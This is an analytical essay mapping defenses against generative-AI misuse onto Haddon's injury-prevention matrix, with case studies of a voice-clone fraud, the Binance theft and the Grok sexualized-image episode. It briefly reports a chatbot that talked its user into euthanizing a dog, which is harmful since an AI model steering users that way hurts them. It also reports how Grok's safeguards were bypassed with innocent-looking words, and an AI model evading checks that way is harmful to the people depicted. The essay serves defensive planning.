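# Defenses against AI misuse, mapped with the injury prevention framework

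## How injury prevention divides a harm into causes and phases

The Haddon matrix is a grid that public health researchers use to list ways of reducing a harm. Its rows are the phases before, during and after the damaging event. Its columns are the factors that contribute to the damage: the person hurt, whatever hurts them, and the surroundings. William Haddon Jr., a physician who became the first head of the US federal highway safety agency, developed it for car crashes. Others have since applied it to many kinds of harm, including deliberate harms. No published work seems to have applied it to the misuse of AI models, so there is no earlier version to check the mapping in the following sections against.

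### Generative models and misuse

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, images, audio or computer code on request. The strongest ones are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a letter, write software and explain a chemical process. Misuse is the use of such a model by a person or group (the misuser) who intends harm or knowingly disregards it. Examples include having a model write a fraudulent message or fabricate a sexual image of a classmate. A model that deletes files without being asked to has malfunctioned rather than been misused. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 independent experts helped guide, counts malicious use among three broad categories of risk, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The risks it describes include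 deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

The available defenses against misuse depend partly on who holds the model. Companies run many models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers set by training), and its developer then cannot monitor its use or recall it. Misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary of the 2026 report. IISD is a research institute on sustainable development. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

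The same update reports that developers have responded by combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. One reason to combine them is that, in tests, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. But all of these safeguards are applied to the model or around it. An injury researcher would also ask what can protect the victim, what can change in the surroundings, and what can still help once the harm has begun. The matrix came out of a long debate about those questions.

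### How energy became the agent of injury

Until about 1950, many public health officials regarded injuries as accidents that nobody could predict or control, and therefore as outside science. *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care*, a history from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), dates the change in this view to the 1940s. In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon pointed out that injuries, much like infectious diseases, come in outbreaks, vary with the seasons, and differ between rich and poor and between town and country. According to *From monocausality to systems thinking*, Gordon compared a typhoid outbreak in a circus troupe with a nightclub fire and found a similar pattern of deaths, with a sharp cluster at the start. Researchers could therefore look for the causes of injury, as epidemiologists already did for disease, in the host (the person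 at risk), the agent and the environment.

Gordon was less successful at identifying the agent. Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, credited him with the main insight but corrected him on this point. In classic epidemiology, an agent is something whose action is necessary for a specific kind of damage, as the typhoid bacterium is for typhoid. Gordon had called a glass-paneled door an agent and compared a loose board to a germ, but neither is necessary for the injury, since people also cut themselves where there are no glass doors and fall where no boards are loose.

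In 1961, the psychologist James Gibson claimed that injury to a living thing comes "only by some energy interchange". The energy may be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon independently reached much the same view three months later and extended it to cases that at first seem not to fit. Water, carbon monoxide and cyanide injure by interfering with the body's own exchange of energy. Frostbite comes from a lack of heat that the body needs, and Haddon proposed the term "negative agent" for such cases.

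This classification is useful in practice because large transfers of energy do not always cause injury. Hugh De Haven, whose work began in the 1940s, studied people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the outcome depends more on how the body meets the force and how much it can bear than on speed alone. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, cite a more extreme case, in which the researcher John Stapp, properly strapped in, went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. So even where nobody can prevent a crash, a better-designed car can keep the people inside it alive, a possibility that the older idea of "accident prevention" had left out.

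Haddon also borrowed from infectious disease the distinction between an agent and its carrier. A living carrier is called a vector, and a lifeless one is called a vehicle. In malaria, the agent is a parasite and the mosquito is its vector. Similarly, a power line is a vehicle of electricity, a hot rivet is a vehicle of heat, and an animal that tears and crushes is a vector of mechanical energy. Haddon complained that even recent work on injuries confused agents with their carriers, and thought this as damaging as confusing the mosquito with the parasite would be in malaria control. The distinction matters because many preventive measures have to act on the carrier, since nobody can do much about the agent itself.

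### Phases and columns

Baker and Haddon explain the three phases with polio. Before the vaccine, parents tried to keep children away from swimming pools and crowds during epidemics, a pre-event measure that reduced their chance of meeting the virus. Vaccination belongs to the event phase because a vaccinated child can still meet the virus but is not paralyzed by it. Post-event measures save the patient's life, reverse the paralysis where possible and help the patient live with any that remains. On the roads, keeping heavy trucks apart from cars is a pre-event measure. Safety belts, guardrails and signposts that give way on impact work during the crash, and ambulances and trauma surgeons help after it.

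A measure's row depends on when it acts against the harm, regardless of when someone puts it in place. A vaccine therefore belongs in the event row, even though a child gets it months or years before any exposure. Some cases are still borderline, and the injury researcher Carol Runyan later proposed a rule for them.

Haddon described the matrix as a family of grids that people should vary to suit their purposes. The simplest has three columns, for the human, the vehicle or vector, and the environment. He often split the environment into physical and sociocultural parts. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*, a study of terrorist bombings in subways, describes four columns: host, agent or vehicle, physical environment and social environment. With three phases, that makes twelve cells. This grid puts the agent and its carrier back into a single column, so anyone filling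 it in has to remember that they are different.

The choice of subway bombings fits the scope of public health, which by the 1980s included deliberate harm as well as accidents. Sleet and colleagues record that the CDC set up a Violence Epidemiology Branch in 1983.

### An industrial machine, cell by cell

Haddon's 1980 example is a factory machine that can catch a worker's hand. The agent is mechanical energy and the machine is its vehicle. He used the three-column grid and gave one measure for each cell.

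| Phase | Human | Vehicle (the machine) | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Make workers better at avoiding injury | Shield the moving parts | Supervise the work better |
| Event | Do not hire people who are easily injured | Automatic shutoff and alarm when the machine catches someone | Alarms that other people can set off |
| Post-event | Teach workers what to do once injured | Emergency release for a hand still caught in the stopped machine | Emergency care, later treatment and rehabilitation |

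The top row covers the time before anyone touches a moving part. A trained worker keeps clear, the shield keeps hands out even when the worker is careless, and a supervisor notices bad habits. In the middle row, the machine has caught someone. The automatic shutoff cuts the energy at its source, and the alarm in the environment column is for when a colleague sees the trouble first. The hiring rule belongs in this event row, even though hiring comes long before any accident, because a body's resistance matters only while the energy is acting on it. The polio vaccine is in the event row for the same reason.

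The emergency release shows where Haddon drew the other boundary, between the event and post-event phases. The release belongs to the post-event phase even though the hand is still trapped, because the machine has stopped, no more energy is going into the hand, and the remaining task is to limit the consequences.

Haddon added a results row below the nine cells. It lists injured people, damaged equipment and disrupted surroundings, each with its costs, followed by a grand total. He also suggested drawing arrows between cells that affect one another. A planner could then note, for each cell, how much money and effort had gone into it, how well the measures worked, what research existed or was missing, and which measures deserved priority given their costs and their effect on the total. An empty cell shows only that nobody has listed anything there, so the planner still has to judge whether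 something should be.

### Ten strategies

Haddon also developed a list of strategies, which he considered in many respects more satisfactory than the matrix. He began it in 1962 and published a well-known version in 1970 under the title *On the Escape of Tigers*. That version dealt with energy only. By 1980 he had widened it to every environmental hazard, and he expressly included weapons, microbes and regimes that wage war. In short form, with one of his examples for each, the strategies are:

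1. Prevent the hazard from coming into being (do not produce plutonium).
2. Reduce the amount of it (put less lead in paint).
3. Prevent the release of a hazard that already exists (pasteurize milk).
4. Change how fast or how widely it escapes from its source (fit brakes or shutoff valves).
5. Separate the hazard in time or space from what needs protection (evacuate people).
6. Put a physical barrier between them (wear surgical gloves).
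7. Change the hazard's basic qualities (use roadside poles that break away).
8. Make the person or thing at risk more resistant (immunize).
9. Begin to counter the damage already done (free trapped miners).
10. Stabilize, repair and rehabilitate (rebuild after an earthquake).

The list follows a hazard from its creation to the recovery of its victims, while the grid sorts the same measures by phase and by what they act on. For example, a shield over moving parts is a barrier in the list and a pre-event vehicle measure in the grid. Using both makes it harder to overlook something. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, single out the list's first strategy because it makes planners ask whether dangerous products, such as all-terrain vehicles and certain handguns, have to exist.

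### Passive and active measures

Runyan and Baker observe that most of the ten strategies can protect people who do nothing for their own safety. In the early 1960s, Haddon introduced the terms "passive" for measures that require no action from the people they protect and "active" for measures that require a good deal of it. Purifying a city's water protects everyone who drinks it, whereas telling people to boil their water protects only those who boil it every time. Haddon treated the two as ends of a scale and argued from the long experience of public health agencies that proven passive measures should have much higher priority.

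His evidence came from attempts to get people to wear seat belts. Baker and Haddon report a test of a professionally made television campaign for belt use in a community with two separate television cables. Households on one cable saw the messages many times, but belt use did not rise. Showing the campaign across the United States would have cost about seven million dollars. A buzzer and warning light in 1972 cars did no better, since most people found ways around them.

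Carmakers then fitted 1974 models with starter locks, designed to keep the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. In early figures, about half of drivers wore belts in cars with the locks, compared with a quarter in cars without them. Baker and Haddon called this a substantial improvement but noted that almost half of the drivers had still found a way to avoid wearing a belt.

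The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports a count at 138 sites in and around six cities, in which 59 percent of drivers in 1974 cars with the locks wore belts, against 28 percent in 1973 cars with only the buzzer. It says the gain shrank over time as motorists disconnected the device. Congress, responding to public anger, barred the government from requiring the locks, and a reminder lasting four to eight seconds replaced them. In a test on rental cars, also described in *Buckling Up*, 13.1 percent of drivers with the eight-second reminder wore their belts, against 12.8 percent with no reminder. By 1979 only about 14 percent of American drivers used belts, according to Bigelow's *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts* (1979).

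Later experience with seat belts gives less support to the rule favoring passive protection. In the 1980s carmakers tried belts that closed around the occupant automatically, but they were cumbersome and unreliable, and owners could unfasten them. Bigelow had already found that about a fifth of owners defeated the automatic belts in one Volkswagen model. When people can switch off a passive measure, its protection depends on their choosing to leave it on. Meanwhile the ordinary belt, an active measure, became far more widely used than people in 1974 could have expected. The Transportation Research Board credits state belt laws and well-publicized police enforcement. Front-seat belt use reached 91.3 percent in 2025, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a survey by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

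So an active measure can reach nearly everyone, given laws, fines and about forty years. The people it still misses are hard to reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ding! Ding! Ding! The long, strange fight over your car’s seat-belt chime* (2026) reports that some buy six-dollar gadgets to silence the warning chime, and people without belts account for roughly half of all deaths in vehicles. Air bags, which became standard, require no action from the people in the vehicle.

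### Haddon's two cautions

Haddon attached two warnings to both the matrix and the list of strategies. One is that they help people think, teach and compare programs, but provide no formula for what to do in a given case. They can help a society find and weigh ways to reduce workplace injuries, but they cannot settle whether it should reduce them. In the machine example, the rule against hiring people who are easily injured has its own cell, just as the automatic shutoff does, and nothing in the grid marks the rule as unfair. Runyan later added criteria for choosing among such measures.

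The other warning is that the analysis centers on the available ways to reduce damage rather than on its causes. Pasteurization controls milk-borne diseases even when nobody knows which microbes are in the milk. Officials can evacuate the streets around a burning chemical plant before anyone has identified the fumes.

Baker and Haddon had argued from this in 1974 that priority should go to the measures that reduce losses most, whether or not they address the main cause. They applied this even to drunk driving, though by their own figures between half and three-quarters of the drivers who apparently caused the crashes that killed them had been drinking, most of them heavily. Air bags and well-designed guardrails save lives when the driver is drunk, and also when the driver is inexperienced or suicidal, when a tire bursts, or when the road is icy.

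## Who is the host and what is the agent in AI misuse

To fill in the matrix for AI misuse, a planner first has to decide who is the host and what is the agent. There are at least four candidates: the victim, the misuser, the model, and whatever the misuser makes with it. Nobody seems to have settled the question for AI, so any answer has to rest on Haddon's criteria and on how others have handled deliberate harm. On both grounds, the best choice is to treat the victim as the host and whatever does the damage as the agent. The model is then a vehicle and the misuser a vector, and both go in the agent column.

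| Column | What belongs in it | Example: a cloned voice defrauds a company | Example: a fabricated sexual image of a pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The person, group or organization at risk of harm | The company and the employee who takes the call | The pupil |
| Agent, with its vehicle and vector | What does the damage on reaching the host, the model or tool that brings it, and the misuser | The false message, the voice model and the fraudster | The image, the image generator and the classmate who uses it |
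| Technical environment | The physical and digital surroundings | The telephone network and the payment system | The platforms on which the image spreads |
| Social environment | Laws, norms, institutions and procedures | The company's rules for approving payments | School rules and the law on such images |

Most versions of the grid call the third column the physical environment. *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response in Asymmetric Warfare* (2022) allows users to adapt the terms to their setting, and "technical" suits harms that travel mainly through networks. A platform is like a road, part of the surroundings that everyone shares. It also carries the harmful image, so one could call it a vehicle too, but the model is more like a car because the misuser directs it.

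### Why the model is a vehicle

Under Haddon's test, an agent must be necessary for the damage and specific to it, and an AI model is neither. Fraudsters deceived employees with forged letters and phone calls long before voice cloning existed, and people made fake sexual images with ordinary editing software. The same general-purpose model can also help with a fraudulent letter, malicious code or a school essay. The fraud does require a false message that reaches the employee and that the employee believes, so that message is the agent. Calling the model the agent repeats Gordon's mistake about the glass-paneled door.

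Describing the damage more narrowly, for example as harm from an AI-cloned voice, does not establish that the model is the agent. That harm cannot happen without a model, but the same argument would justify Gordon in treating a glass door as the agent, since nobody suffers a glass-door injury without one.

Models probably make some harms so cheap and easy to cause that many of them would not otherwise have happened. This is a better objection, but it does not make the model an agent. Hardly anyone catches malaria without a mosquito, yet the mosquito is only the vector. A vector can be indispensable in practice, and it can be the best place to intervene.

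Weapons are a closer parallel. Baker and Haddon considered mechanical energy the agent in most weapon injuries. Haddon called a bullet a vehicle of injury, and in a passage on how people used to explain injuries, he listed assassins and spears among the vectors and vehicles. So he had already classed a human attacker as a carrier, though only in passing.

The choice of agent affects which defenses a planner looks for. A planner who treats the model as the agent will look mainly for ways to control that model, but the misuser may be able to switch to another model or write a fraudulent message by hand. A rule that employees must call back on a known number before paying can keep the message from working, however the fraudster made it.

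Under Haddon's test, the victim's weaknesses also don't belong in the agent column. He faulted an earlier writer, King, for listing aging and poor nutrition as causes of accidents alongside true agents, when they only make the host more susceptible. Similarly, people who have never heard of voice cloning are easier to deceive, so measures to inform people about it belong in the host column.

The test fits messages less well than it fits germs. A laboratory can identify a malaria parasite before it has made anyone ill, whereas an urgent request for payment may have the same wording whether it is honest or fraudulent. Hoffmann (2025) writes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that guardrails that stop a model from writing phishing emails will probably also stop it from writing other emails, because the model lacks the context to recognize malicious intent. Haddon did not apply this test to the hazards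 in his ten strategies. For misuse, "agent" is best used in the same looser sense, with the strict test kept as a check against mistaking carriers for agents.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, divides AI harm into similar elements. Its AI Harm Framework requires that an entity experience harm, or potential harm, directly linked to the behavior of an AI system. Hoffmann calls the events between the system's deployment and the harm the "chain of harm". The entity corresponds to the host and the AI system to the vehicle. CSET's definition has no separate term for what passes between them, which the injury prevention framework calls the agent.

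CSET also counts tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly or which has no material effect. The host column therefore extends well beyond the bodily injuries that Haddon studied. The pupil in the fabricated image is a host even if they suffer no physical injury or financial loss.

### Where earlier matrices put the attacker

The clearest precedent is a matrix by Carol Runyan, printed in *Haddon Matrix Applied to the Problem of Workplace Violence* from the Northwest Portland Area Indian Health Board, a tribal health organization in the United States. Runyan labels the host column "Victim" and puts weapons and the assailant together in the next column. Some measures in that column target the weapon, such as making it harder to conceal, and others target the assailant, such as watching potentially volatile employees and teaching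 clients to manage their anger. The host column includes training workers to recognize potentially violent customers and signal for help, and providing crisis counseling after an assault. This layout carries over to AI with little change if the model replaces the weapon and the misuser replaces the assailant.

The matrix has no obvious column for healthcare providers and first responders, who are neither the victims nor the attackers in a chemical attack. In *Extending injury prevention methodology to chemical terrorism preparedness*, Varney, Hirshon and colleagues (2006) used the matrix to plan for a release of the nerve agent sarin in a large city, in an exercise with nineteen city, state, federal and military agencies. Sarin meets Haddon's test, since nobody gets sarin poisoning without it. They concluded that planners could change most of the factors identified in the exercise, mainly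 by educating healthcare providers and first responders.

Yan and Yu (2019), in *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*, took a different approach for subway bombings. Their panel of nine experts grouped the terrorists with the medical staff, apparently in the host column, and considered the hazardous materials and the environment separately. The pre-event factors therefore include both the terrorists' determination and abilities and the training of medical staff.

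This makes some sense in a study of medical response, where the question is what makes the rescuers' work harder. The attackers' choices greatly affect how hard that work is. Only nine of the 111 bombings in Yan and Yu's data were suicide attacks, but they accounted for 136 of the 250 recorded deaths. However, passengers appear mostly as people to evacuate and treat, and there is little about how they could protect themselves. For misuse, it seems cleaner to count rescuers and their counterparts, such as a bank's fraud team or a platform's moderators, among the institutions in the social environment and keep the host column for the victims.

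Barnett, Balicer and colleagues (2005) warned in *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* that the contents of each cell of the matrix are open to the subjective interpretation of whoever prepares it. So planners cannot choose between Runyan's arrangement and Yan and Yu's on precedent alone, and the choice depends on which one helps them find more of the useful measures.

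### The case for treating the misuser as the host

Yan and Yu's grouping suggests a rival definition, in which the host is the person whose behavior the planner wants to change. A car-crash matrix in *A life course approach to injury prevention* fits this definition, since its host column lists the driver's skills, experience and speeding, along with seat belt use. By analogy, the host in AI misuse would be the misuser, and the column would hold warnings, account closures and anything else that might change the misuser's mind.

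This view has some merit because misuse, unlike the spread of disease by mosquitoes, starts with a decision. A misuser may give up when faced with a penalty or adapt to a new safeguard. Someone who thinks of the misuser only as a carrier could easily forget this.

In Haddon's matrix, drivers are in the host column because a crash can hurt them. They also control the car, so the column can cover both their behavior and their vulnerability. In AI misuse, the person who causes the harm is usually not the person harmed. If the misuser takes the host column, the victim has no place in the grid, and nothing prompts the planner to ask how the victim could resist the harm or recover from it. If the two share the column, some of Haddon's strategies make sense for only one of them. For example, a planner would want to make the target of a fraud more resistant to damage, but not the fraudster.

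The best evidence on who is harmed comes from Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They searched two public databases by hand and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. For each incident, they recorded up to two harmed groups and every contributing failure. Most incidents harmed people or organizations that had not directly and intentionally interacted with the system. Malicious use was the most common failure (198 cases), ahead of problematic data collection (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) and false statements by the model (56). The most common category of harm was to people's autonomy, and in all but one case it affected someone other than the user. Most of the autonomy cases caused by malicious use were impersonations.

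This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues define malicious use as a bad actor's use of generative AI to facilitate harm to others. In those 198 cases, the victim and the user therefore differ almost by definition. The count does show that such cases make up a large share of reported incidents, about 40 percent, but that share depends on what people report. Li and colleagues expect the databases to contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfake impersonations, and too few problems from inside companies. When a report left the harm unclear, they assumed the worst case.

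Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which Velázquez and colleagues looked at 639 incidents involving AI systems of all kinds and found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. Some of it may come from method, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents and Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand. In any case, most of the harms in the earlier study were not malicious. The user may well be the host when a product malfunctions, but that is weak evidence about who the host is in misuse.

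The grid still covers the misuser's behavior when the victim is the host. Runyan put anger management for clients in the agent column, and a warning to a would-be misuser can go there too, as a measure aimed at the vector. Criminal penalties belong in the social environment column.

A more serious worry is that a column for victims will lead people to blame them. Haddon observed that emphasizing individuals usually has this effect, and he accused carmakers of doing it to avoid building safer cars. In the grid, "host" means only someone who can be hurt, and others may be entirely responsible for preventing the harm.

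Some harms involve more than one misuser. Hoffmann distinguishes misuse, where only the user intends harm, from harm by design, where the developer intends it too, and classes apps that fabricate nude images as harm by design. Li and colleagues found that every tool they could identify behind such images was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. The app's maker has therefore misused the underlying model, and the app's user is a second misuser. The agent column can hold two vehicles and two vectors, as long as the planner notes which of them a safeguard acts on. Hoffmann also points out that intent comes in degrees, from unforeseeable consequences to reckless disregard of obvious ones. An app maker counts as a misuser for knowingly disregarding the harm, but not for failing to think of it.

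### Self-harm, influence campaigns and pathogens

A user who asks a model for help with self-harm is both the host and the misuser. *Sex-specific analysis of traumatic brain injury events* concludes that the host can also be the agent, as when someone faints and falls. But that study defines the agent as everything that determines whether an injury results, which is much broader than Haddon's definition. Under Haddon's definition, the agent in a fall is mechanical energy, and the agent in a self-poisoning is the poison. The person is both the host and the vector.

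The overlap matters because measures for the two roles can conflict. Closing an account is a reasonable way to hinder a fraudster, but it may cut off a person in crisis from a source of help. When the measures conflict, the person's role as host should come first, because the purpose is to protect them. Li and colleagues' definition of malicious use covers only harm to others, so it excludes cases where one person is both host and agent. Cases where a chatbot talks its user into something harmful are different. For example, their data include a chatbot that convinced its user to euthanize their dog, which was not misuse because the user had no wish to do harm.

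An influence campaign, such as a series of fabricated videos before an election, may have no single victim who can point to any damage. Li and colleagues therefore count "society" as a possible victim, defined as a large or disparate group of people and their institutions. Political and economic harms fell on society in all but one of their cases. Those that involved malicious use were mostly deepfakes that spread false stories about politicians, groups of voters or current events.

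A host can be a group, but "society" is too broad a label for the matrix because institutions and norms already have their own column. If a campaign tries to mislead voters about where to vote, those voters are the host, and the election office that can correct the false information is part of the social environment. If the campaign is meant to destroy trust in the election office, the office becomes a host. A politician shown in a fake video is another host, with different needs from the voters who watch it, and a planner may do better to draw up a separate matrix for each. It may be hard to tell whether a group has been harmed. The incident databases record single events, so harm that builds up over months is unlikely to appear in them.

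If someone makes a pathogen with the help of AI, the agent is the pathogen, and the model is a vehicle only in an extended sense, because it does not carry the pathogen to anyone. At most, it gives the misuser information that helps in making or releasing the pathogen. This puts the model at least one step further from the host than a voice generator is. Infected people become vectors when they pass the disease on.

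Barnett and colleagues put the influenza virus in a column for agents and vectors. They concluded that planners could intervene in the other three columns at every phase, but generally not in this one, because viruses are hard to modify. Israeli planners had to prepare for a wide range of infection and death rates because they could not know in advance what the virus would be like. Planners would be in much the same position once a deliberately made pathogen was spreading. Before its release, they would have more options than with natural influenza, because the column also contains an AI model, whose answers the developer may be able to restrict, and a misuser, whom the police may be able to stop.

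### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, using Binance's own AI as one of their tools. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies this, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

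Constantin and Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, summarize Binance's account of the hack. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the wallets that hold Binance's cryptocurrency set out to install an AI coding tool. The engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

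In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After several rounds of interviews they sent a coding test containing malicious code, which gave them control of that engineer's computer. On October 20 they used the computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They drained 233 million XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other cryptocurrencies.

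Binance is the host because the hackers stole from its wallets and it has pledged to cover its customers' losses. The hackers are the vector and the malicious code is the agent. The coding test, the compromised computers and the AI tool were vehicles at different stages. The AI tool counts as a vehicle even though it belonged to the victim, just as the machine in Haddon's factory example is a vehicle even though it is part of the workplace. The second engineer carried the malicious code into the company, much as an infected person carries a disease, but intended no harm and remains part of the host.

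Hoffmann lists attacks on AI systems separately from misuse but notes that people often attack a system in order to misuse it. Hackers who steal by using a company's AI tool from a hijacked computer are misusing the tool, whether or not they also tampered with it.

The theft also shows how small the model's part in a misuse case can be. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post for *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the victim's own AI was new and that the other steps did not require a model. Landymore speculates that the hackers may have used AI to fabricate the personal photos and videos they used to win the second engineer's trust. Greig quotes Tom Robinson of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic as saying that even the laundering, which involved about 40,000 transactions, was probably ordinary automation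 under human oversight.

Segal's advice accordingly has little to do with the model. For the technical environment, Segal suggests running unvetted code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. For the social environment, Segal wants companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports running a malicious file, because an engineer who did so during a secret job interview has a reason to keep quiet about it.

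## When a misuse event begins and ends

A safeguard counts as pre-event, event or post-event depending on what the planner takes the event to be. The event seems obvious in a car crash, but a misuse case can run for months, from the misuser's first request to a model until the victim's last dealings with a bank or a court. The planner has to decide which part of it corresponds to the crash. The most useful choice is to start the event when the harmful output reaches the victim or the victim's systems and end it when the output stops acting on them.

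### Runyan's rules on phases

Carol Runyan pointed out that most injuries result from a sequence of steps, so planners have to choose which step starts the event. In a school shooting, it could be when a teenager takes a gun out of a backpack, points it, fires it or hits someone. Runyan called the choice arbitrary but thought planners had to make it carefully, because everything else is classed as before or after it.

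Like Haddon, Runyan sorted measures by when they act rather than when someone installs them. A smoke detector does nothing until there is smoke, so it belongs in the event row. A self-extinguishing cigarette is a pre-event measure because it goes out before it can light the sofa. As a check, Runyan suggested completing a sentence that names the measure, the factor it changes and the phase in which it acts. For example, a rule that employees must call back before paying changes the social environment and acts once a fraudulent message has arrived.

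A response to one event can also prevent the next. Punishing a drunk driver after a crash is a post-event measure for that crash and may be a pre-event measure for a later one. At Binance, a warning to the whole wallet team in July would have been a post-event response to the June intrusion and a pre-event defense against the one that began in September.

### Three possible starting points

A misuse event could start when the model produces the output, when the output reaches the victim, or when the victim suffers a loss. The table classifies four defenses against a voice-clone fraud under each choice, assuming the event always ends when the company stops believing the false message.

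| Defense | Event starts when the model produces the voice | Event starts when the call reaches the employee | Event starts when the money leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check before anyone can use the voice model | Pre-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| Refusal training | Event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| Calling back on a known number | Event | Event | Pre-event |
| Recovering the money after the fraud comes to light | Post-event | Post-event | Post-event |

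Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is hard to place if the event starts with production. The table puts it in the event row because the refusal comes after the misuser has asked, just as the output is about to appear. But a model that declines at once has produced nothing, so one could call the refusal pre-event. The row would then depend on whether the model stopped before its first word or after its tenth. If the event starts on arrival, refusal training is pre-event in both cases.

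Starting the event with the loss leaves the event row almost empty, because a transfer takes only a moment. It also puts calling back in the same row as refusal training, even though the fraudster is already on the phone. At Binance, the hackers were inside the company's systems for at least nine days before they took any money. A planner who started the event with the loss would group alarms that might have caught them during that time with measures to keep them out.

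Starting the event on arrival keeps these apart, and it matches Baker and Haddon's treatment of polio, in which the event begins when the child comes into contact with the virus. It also means that a message starts the same event whether the misuser wrote it by hand or with an open-weight model. Failed attempts count too, so a call that the employee sees through is still an event, just as a crash in which no one is hurt is still a crash. Planners can learn what worked from these failed attempts.

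The drawback of this definition is that nearly everything a developer does to a model falls in the pre-event row. If the agent column has few entries in the event row, the definition is part of the reason.

The meaning of "reaches" depends on the harm. Malicious code reaches the host when it enters the host's computers, and a pathogen reaches a person when it enters their body, perhaps days before any symptoms. A fabricated sexual image hurts its subject partly through what other people see, so it is best to treat the image as reaching the subject as soon as anyone besides its maker can see it, even if the subject does not yet know.

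### A voice-clone payment fraud

*A Safety by Design Governance Approach to Addressing AI-Facilitated Online Harms* (Forbes, Hua and Brimble, 2025) puts worldwide losses from deepfake scams at $200 million in the first quarter of 2025. The timeline here is illustrative and does not describe a documented case.

On Monday, a fraudster collects recordings of a finance director's talks and asks a voice model to clone the voice. If the model refuses, or its provider closes the fraudster's account, the fraud stops in the pre-event phase. The event begins at two o'clock on Tuesday, when the fraudster phones an employee, poses as the director and asks for an urgent transfer. The employee may follow company rules and call the director back, or the bank may hold the payment for an hour because the recipient is new. Both are event measures, even though the employee's company wrote its rule and the bank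 programmed its hold long before. If the employee calls the director back at ten past two, the event ends after ten minutes with no money lost.

Suppose instead that the payment leaves at three. The event continues, because the employee still believes the caller and agrees to a second transfer at four. It ends at five, when the real director hears about the payments and denies having asked for them. The money may still be moving between accounts, but the false message has stopped acting, like the machine in Haddon's example, so the bank's attempt to recover the money is post-event.

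### The Grok images

The sexualized images that people made with the chatbot Grok around January 2026 often reached other people almost as soon as they were made. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, and its sister company X Corp. runs the social network X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which examines both companies under the country's privacy law, explains that when people address the @Grok account in a public thread on X, the resulting image is public by default, but when they use Grok's separate app and website or the private chat within X, others can see the image only if the user shares a link.

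The @Grok account became able to generate images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. On December 23 and 24, xAI added a button for editing images on X, including other people's. By December 28 the companies knew that people were using Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from @Grok between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated about three million sexualized images from a random sample of 20,000. Its figure is higher partly because it also includes images of men and children. The group based its estimate of more than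 23,000 sexualized images of children on 101 such images in the sample.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the mentions of @Grok in its data were replies to other people's posts. The edited image therefore usually appeared in the same public thread as the original post. Nobody had time to intervene between the image's production and its appearance there, so only a pre-event measure could have prevented the event. The pre-event safeguards failed on a very large scale. The companies told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around them with innocent-looking words such as "floss", but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough.

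On January 8, X limited image generation through @Grok to paying users, and xAI blocked the account from answering requests for sexualized images of identifiable people. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to under 10 percent by January 13 and 14. xAI says it extended the block to its app and website on January 14, but AI Forensics reported that Grok could still produce sexualized images of individuals on January 20. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada criticized the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce these technical measures.

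Blocking new requests was a pre-event measure for images nobody had made yet. It did nothing about the images already on X, where the event was still going on. According to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still on X on January 15.

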